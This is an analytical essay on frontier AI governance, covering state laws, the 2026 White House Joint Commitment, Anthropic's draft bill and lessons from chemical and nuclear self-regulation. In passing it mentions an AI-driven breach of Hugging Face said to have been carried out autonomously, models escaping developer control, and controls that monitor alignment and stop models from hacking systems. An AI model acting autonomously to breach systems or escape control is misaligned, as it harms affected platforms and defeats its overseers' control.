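Legislators in California and New York tried to go further. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required annual outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it focused on the size and cost of models instead of the risks of how people used them. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a similar ban, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December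 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, usually less time than California allows, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' laws require developers to publish a framework, but neither includes the ban on dangerous releases. The companies had already agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks, and had accepted a version of the ban under which they would judge the danger themselves.

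### A code as evidence of reasonable care

A voluntary code can also matter in court even if no statute mentions it. In American negligence law, someone who causes harm is liable if they failed to take reasonable care, and courts accept an industry's usual practice as evidence of what was reasonable. A victim's lawyer could point out that 20 companies promised in Seoul to assess risks before deployment. A developer that skipped this step, even one that had not signed, would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it to assess the risks.

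The developer could use the same evidence in its defense by showing that it had done everything in the code, which would help but not guarantee success. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have lagged in adopting a new and available device. A court could likewise decide that all AI developers had tested too little, even if each had followed the accepted code.

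To reach that conclusion, however, the court would need another way to judge whether testing was adequate. In 1932 it was clear that a radio would have brought the forecast. It is much harder to say what test would have revealed a dangerous capability, and many of the people qualified to testify have worked for developers or helped write the codes. In practice, a weak code could therefore protect a company more than it should.

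Courts have had little opportunity to consider this argument for frontier AI. The closest case is a class action against OpenAI over an AI-driven breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated a California computer fraud law, and they cite SB 53 to argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying the system acted autonomously. They are not asking the court to treat a voluntary code as the standard of care, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The case does show that private lawyers will try to use a transparency law to support other claims.

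Duball reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harms from chatbots. A company facing that uncertainty has a reason to want a recognized code, because it can more easily prove that it followed a code than that it was careful.

### The Frontier Model Forum

None of these laws specifies in detail how to test a model for a dangerous capability. The White House pledges gave the task of working that out largely to the companies, through a shared forum. Four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, five days after the pledges, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has since published guidance on thresholds, tests of dangerous capabilities and assessments by outsiders.

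This guidance is not legally binding, but it could become part of how companies comply with SB 53. The law requires a company to explain in its framework how it has incorporated national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum is an obvious source of industry consensus on frontier AI, so its members can help write the practices that they must then address in their frameworks.

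This influence has limits. SB 53 requires a company to explain its approach, not to adopt everything the Forum recommends, and a regulator could prefer an international standard where one exists. It is likely to be greater on a company that crosses the law's size threshold for the first time, because that company would need a framework quickly and the most detailed advice available would come partly from its largest competitors.

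### When an organization's procedures become the law's standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process in which organizations help to define what the law requires of them. They developed the idea by studying American laws against discrimination at work, which said little about how an employer should prevent it. Employers set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended as protection against lawsuits. Judges gradually came to treat these measures as signs that an employer had obeyed the law.

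In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures, sometimes inferring that an employer had not discriminated simply because the procedures existed. Deference was most likely when plaintiffs had little power or when judges had to rule on something they could not observe directly.

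The second condition clearly applies to frontier AI. A regulator can check whether a company has a safety framework much more easily than whether its model is safe. The EU's AI Act is also the kind of law that usually starts the process, because it tells providers to assess and reduce systemic risks without saying exactly how. Companies responded with frameworks that many of them already had, and the code made such a framework its main requirement.

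The theory fits less well in other respects. The employers Edelman studied created their procedures in response to a law, while Anthropic published its framework before any law required one. California's legislature then openly wrote the procedure into a statute, so it did not depend on judges deferring to it over several decades. The EU's AI Office can also test a model itself, whereas most judges could not test a grievance procedure.

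The last stage of the process has also not happened yet, since no court or regulator is known to have accepted a framework as proof that a model was safe. For now, legal endogeneity is more useful as a warning than as a description of what has happened. That would change if, for example, the AI Office closed an inquiry because a company had followed its framework, without checking whether the framework had reduced the risk.

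### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House pledges of 2023 were to last only until regulation came, which at first seemed likely to happen soon. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, which made part of the information-sharing pledge compulsory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress did not replace it.

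*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

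Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
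3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The first point covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models. The 2023 White House text included no promise of a board committee or an auditor for the company's own controls. But NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to.

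The most important addition is the promise of an audit, but the auditor would check only whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are strict enough, so a developer that always meets its own low standard could pass. The quoted passages do not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or whether the results will be public. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal when asking who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her question is fair, although Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules on who may do the work.

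The deadlines that the companies and the White House set in early December are less firm than they look. For the technical controls, the companies only have to announce a plan by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards a month later. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

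The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies understood they had to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. In 2023, too, the government obtained a general promise and left the companies to supply the detail.

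### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

In the Joint Commitment, the signatories say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the commitment as a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, which suggests that self-regulation would be more permanent.

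Other evidence from the same day points towards replacement. Hours before the text appeared, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force, and called consensus on new ones "elusive". Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they were so complex. Specialists interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried about a similar dependence on company expertise.

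Trump had opposed regulation long before the companies signed anything, so the Joint Commitment probably did not cause the lack of a federal law. It more likely gives opponents of a bill something to cite. Lawmakers in California and the EU wanted binding rules, and earlier promises did not stop them and supplied some of the content. Whether a pledge leads to law seems to depend mainly on whether the legislature already wants a law.

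The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would set standards for those evaluators. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Anthropic has been circulating a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The company confirmed the draft was its own and said it represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, a policy document, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's authorship is therefore certain, whereas outsiders have to infer company authorship of the international texts from shared phrases and the timing of meetings.

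Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The figures mirror those in California's laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). But California's SB 53 uses them to help define which risks a company must describe and report, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government may act.

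Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would owe no deference to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market.

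Evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so those standards would most likely come from the evaluators and the companies that hire them.

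The draft improves on the Joint Commitment because it would make outside evaluation compulsory. Hashim also prefers it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. But it could be worse than the existing state laws, since it would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks a court order against a dangerous model would probably become harder to get.

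Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. The draft does protect the company, but Hashim also mentions a less damning reason, that the executive branch had targeted Anthropic and the company wanted protection against arbitrary orders. Requiring a court to approve a block is a reasonable safeguard against a vindictive official, but that does not explain why evaluators should be able to certify themselves.

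After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

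## The case for building standards on developer practice

Anthropic's draft bill drew criticism partly because a developer had written the terms of its own supervision. But there is a serious case for basing standards on what developers already do, and some of its supporters also want binding law. Developers know their models best, and it is hard to call a practice impossible when a company already follows it. Companies can also adopt a practice faster than a legislature can act, and if many of them share it, governments gain a common vocabulary. Other industries that wrote their own rules offer some evidence about when this works.

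### Knowledge, feasibility and speed

A regulator who wants to know whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon can't safely have volunteers try it, because the experiment could produce weapons. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substance. A human expert can play the part of a future model and advise them by chat, and researchers can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. In an even easier test, researchers can ask the model exam questions and treat a poor score as a sign that it is far from dangerous.

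All of these tests require skill at getting the best performance out of a model, because a model that fails may pass with different prompts, further training or better tools. In 2024, most people with that skill worked for developers or for the few organizations that tested their models.

However, the people who know the most also choose which practices to offer, and a company will tend to offer practices that are easy for it to adopt. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, as saying that there must be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Karnofsky suggested that government institutes publish their own guidance, which could be more ambitious than anything companies had volunteered. The UK had done this in 2023, but the Seoul text later left out several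 of the stricter points.

The argument from feasibility is stronger. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve later models. A rival that opposed any legally required waiting period would have to explain why it could not do the same.

A minimum standard risks becoming a maximum. One company chose fourteen days for itself, and legislators may take that as the most they can reasonably ask. Federal law can also turn a minimum into a maximum by overriding state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint that would write the state laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from going further. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, asks for "surgical" preemption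 that leaves states free to regulate matters such as child safety, but states still couldn't exceed the federal rule on frontier safety.

One argument for building standards on developer practice is speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one, whereas the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends developing risk management the way companies develop AI products, by releasing early versions and improving them.

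A company can fix an early version of a product in a week, but a legislature that has copied an early version of a policy may need years to amend it. Anthropic's old policy specified safeguards for two levels of capability beyond its current models. In February 2026 the company dropped this approach as "overly rigid", according to Williams and Freund. If legislators had written those levels into law in 2023, every developer would still have to follow an approach that Anthropic has dropped.

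Early choices also affect which risks get attention. Karnofsky acknowledges that his approach suits preventable catastrophes much better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Drafters who started from company frameworks therefore had a ready-made method for biological weapons but none for discrimination or job losses.

### If-then commitments as a trial for law

Karnofsky's paper gives the fullest argument for starting with voluntary safety frameworks, and he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind them. The basic rule of such a framework is an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must already be in place.

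His main example involves a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "if" condition is met when a model would give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

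People who disagree about how soon a dangerous model will arrive can all accept this, because the safeguards take effect when it does. Until then, they give up little beyond the cost of the tests.

Karnofsky presented the voluntary stage as a trial. For a year or two, more companies and institutions would publish commitments and learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Formal standards and outside audits would follow. Then, perhaps two years after his paper, policymakers could write regulations based on the commitments that had worked. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wrote that "AI developers should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves". His argument therefore gives little support to keeping the Seoul commitments as a permanent arrangement.

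In practice, the law came before developers had finished their trial of these practices. The EU published its code ten months after Karnofsky's paper, and California's SB 53 took effect sixteen months after it. Both came before there was a mature group of outside auditors. Williams and Freund report that in early 2026 Anthropic was still arguing that broad outside review was not feasible because no well-established organizations did it. California required companies to publish a framework but let them choose the thresholds, and the trial had not yet shown that much more than this was workable.

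A trial can also produce a useful negative result, such as Anthropic's finding that its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. The weakness is that developers run these trials themselves. A drug manufacturer has to say before a trial what would count as success, and regulators would be suspicious if it changed the measure halfway through, but developers face no such rule when they change their thresholds.

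### What Anthropic wanted from governments

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would show that responsible practices were possible, and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to match them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic would also argue for "appropriate societal guardrails" and publish detailed risk analyses to improve public oversight. Under the original safety framework, a model that crossed a threshold was supposed to give governments clear evidence that they needed to act.

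This partly worked, since other companies wrote similar frameworks and lawmakers later built on them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new risk reports appear to contain much the same information as the reports that SB 53 and the EU code require. A developer can therefore reuse much of its work for regulators in both California and the EU, which is the most practical benefit of a common vocabulary. The benefit is smaller when companies use the same word to mean different things, as they do with "threshold".

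But a company whose practice serves as a template for others can abandon it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Karnofsky, who by then worked there, led the rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, he wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Although he had once presented voluntary commitments as a step towards law, he loosened this one partly because he did not expect the law to come.

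This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the Carnegie Endowment paper had already recommended escape clauses for when a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. The Seoul text has no such clause, but governments never made its promise to stop legally binding. The risk that an author will change its mind is therefore a reason to write the most important promises into law sooner, which conflicts with Karnofsky's advice to let them mature first.

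### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Frontier AI has too short a history to show whether self-written rules reduce harm, but the US chemical industry has a longer one. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

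The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Like the signatories in Seoul, each company set its own targets. One code called for ongoing reductions in waste but did not specify how much. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Members graded themselves every year. The association, whose approach a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", never expelled anyone for falling short.

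To find out whether the program reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US law requires from manufacturers. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, so the rest of the industry served as a comparison group. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

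Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the program had slowed its members down, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

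The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after the program began. Members, however, improved no faster than they had before. A trade association could have cited only the industry-wide figures and claimed that the program was a great success.

King and Lenox give two main explanations. Polluters may have joined to hide among better companies (adverse selection), and members may have adopted the codes on paper without doing the work (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since the whole industry often suffers when one company falls short. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found similar collective problems in the program. However, Georgia-Pacific, a member, still considered the program effective, according to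 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The study covers only emissions, while the codes also dealt with accidents and emergency planning. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported more carefully. The comparison with AI is imperfect too, because adverse selection does not fit the Seoul commitments well. The companies with the best safety frameworks were among the first to sign. Moral hazard fits better, since some signatories published very thin frameworks and others published none.

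A similar study of AI would be very difficult. King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' promises because the government already made every large plant report what it released. There is no comparable public record of the harm or near misses that each AI model causes. The incident reports that California and the EU now require could eventually become one, if regulators publish enough of them.

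### Why the nuclear industry did better

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, another industry body that set standards for its own members. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who published a detailed study of the institute in 1994, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

Rees attributed much of the difference to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave its assessment to the commission, which could then inspect for itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored the institute therefore risked regulatory action as well as its peers' disapproval. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator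 that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside penalty | None | Regulator could order a shutdown | None | Fines under the AI Act |
| Outside check | None required | Regulator could inspect | Each company decides | AI Office can evaluate models |
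| Competition between members | Ordinary | Limited by regulation | Intense | Intense |
| Number of members | 160 in 1996 | Fewer | 20 | 21, plus xAI |

The Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care on the first two conditions, and the EU code resembles the nuclear institute. The Commission's power to impose fines is still new, so it is too early to tell whether developers will take the Commission as seriously as nuclear operators took their regulator. Competition is a problem for both texts.

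This evidence covers only two industries, and Rees's conclusion rests on a case study that, unlike King and Lenox's study, had no comparison group. But the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an account of King's later research, reaches similar conclusions about self-regulation more generally. Programs work better when a government or campaign group can put pressure on members, when outsiders check compliance, and when members have a forum for changing the rules. Companies would struggle to apply this pressure themselves because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

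### Amodei, Sacks and the opposite charge

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed binding rules for frontier developers in the United States. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defected could put the public at risk. Stanton sets out his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
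- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models. The government could block releases, training runs and internal use.
- Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside every frontier company.
- A waiting period would stop a much more capable model from immediately helping to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

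*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, well beyond the 14 days Anthropic already observes. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits that would require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, which is close to an if-then commitment for the whole industry.

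David Sacks again called this plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that such costs are hardest on startups.

The charge holds only if the rules apply to those startups. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, and a law with SB 53's limits on revenue and computing power would not cover a small business that adapts an existing model. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether a $500 million revenue limit spares them. Their customers might, for example, demand the same paperwork anyway. Some safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, and Sacks's objection would become much stronger if Congress extended the rules to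 those models.

High costs for small companies would not be enough to make the plan regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the plan would also have to leave the public worse off, and Anthropic would have to be pursuing its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's earlier essay in September, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That gives it a motive to keep the current ranking of AI companies in place. But the company says it has delayed training its next model from November to January, which helps its rivals.

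The details of a proposed rule would be better evidence of regulatory capture than Anthropic's motives. A waiting period for much more capable models would first delay the leading developer, which may well be Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. A limit on the whole industry's pace could instead protect the leader. Sacks would have a better case if Anthropic insisted on the industry-wide limit and gave up the waiting period. Congress has passed nothing so far, so he can at most accuse Anthropic of attempting capture.

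To support the charge of weak rules, critics would have to show that Anthropic's version of a law is weaker than the public interest requires and that it displaced something stronger. The company's own documents help test this. Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not shop for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the draft bill that leaked in October, evaluators could certify themselves. In November, Amodei wanted the government to license them.

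The October draft also made it harder to block a model than the November principles did, because it required a court to find an imminent risk. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism. But Congress votes on bills, so the next draft will be better evidence of what the company wants than the principles are. If that draft still lets evaluators certify themselves, and Congress passes it in place of stronger state laws, it will be hard to rebut the charge that the rules are weak.

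Karpf made a related objection to Amodei's September plan, in which companies would voluntarily let evaluators such as METR work inside them. Amodei had compared these evaluators to bank supervisors. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. King and Lenox drew much the same lesson from the chemical industry. The November plan would partly meet the objection by making access compulsory and letting the government block a model, but only if Congress enacts those powers.
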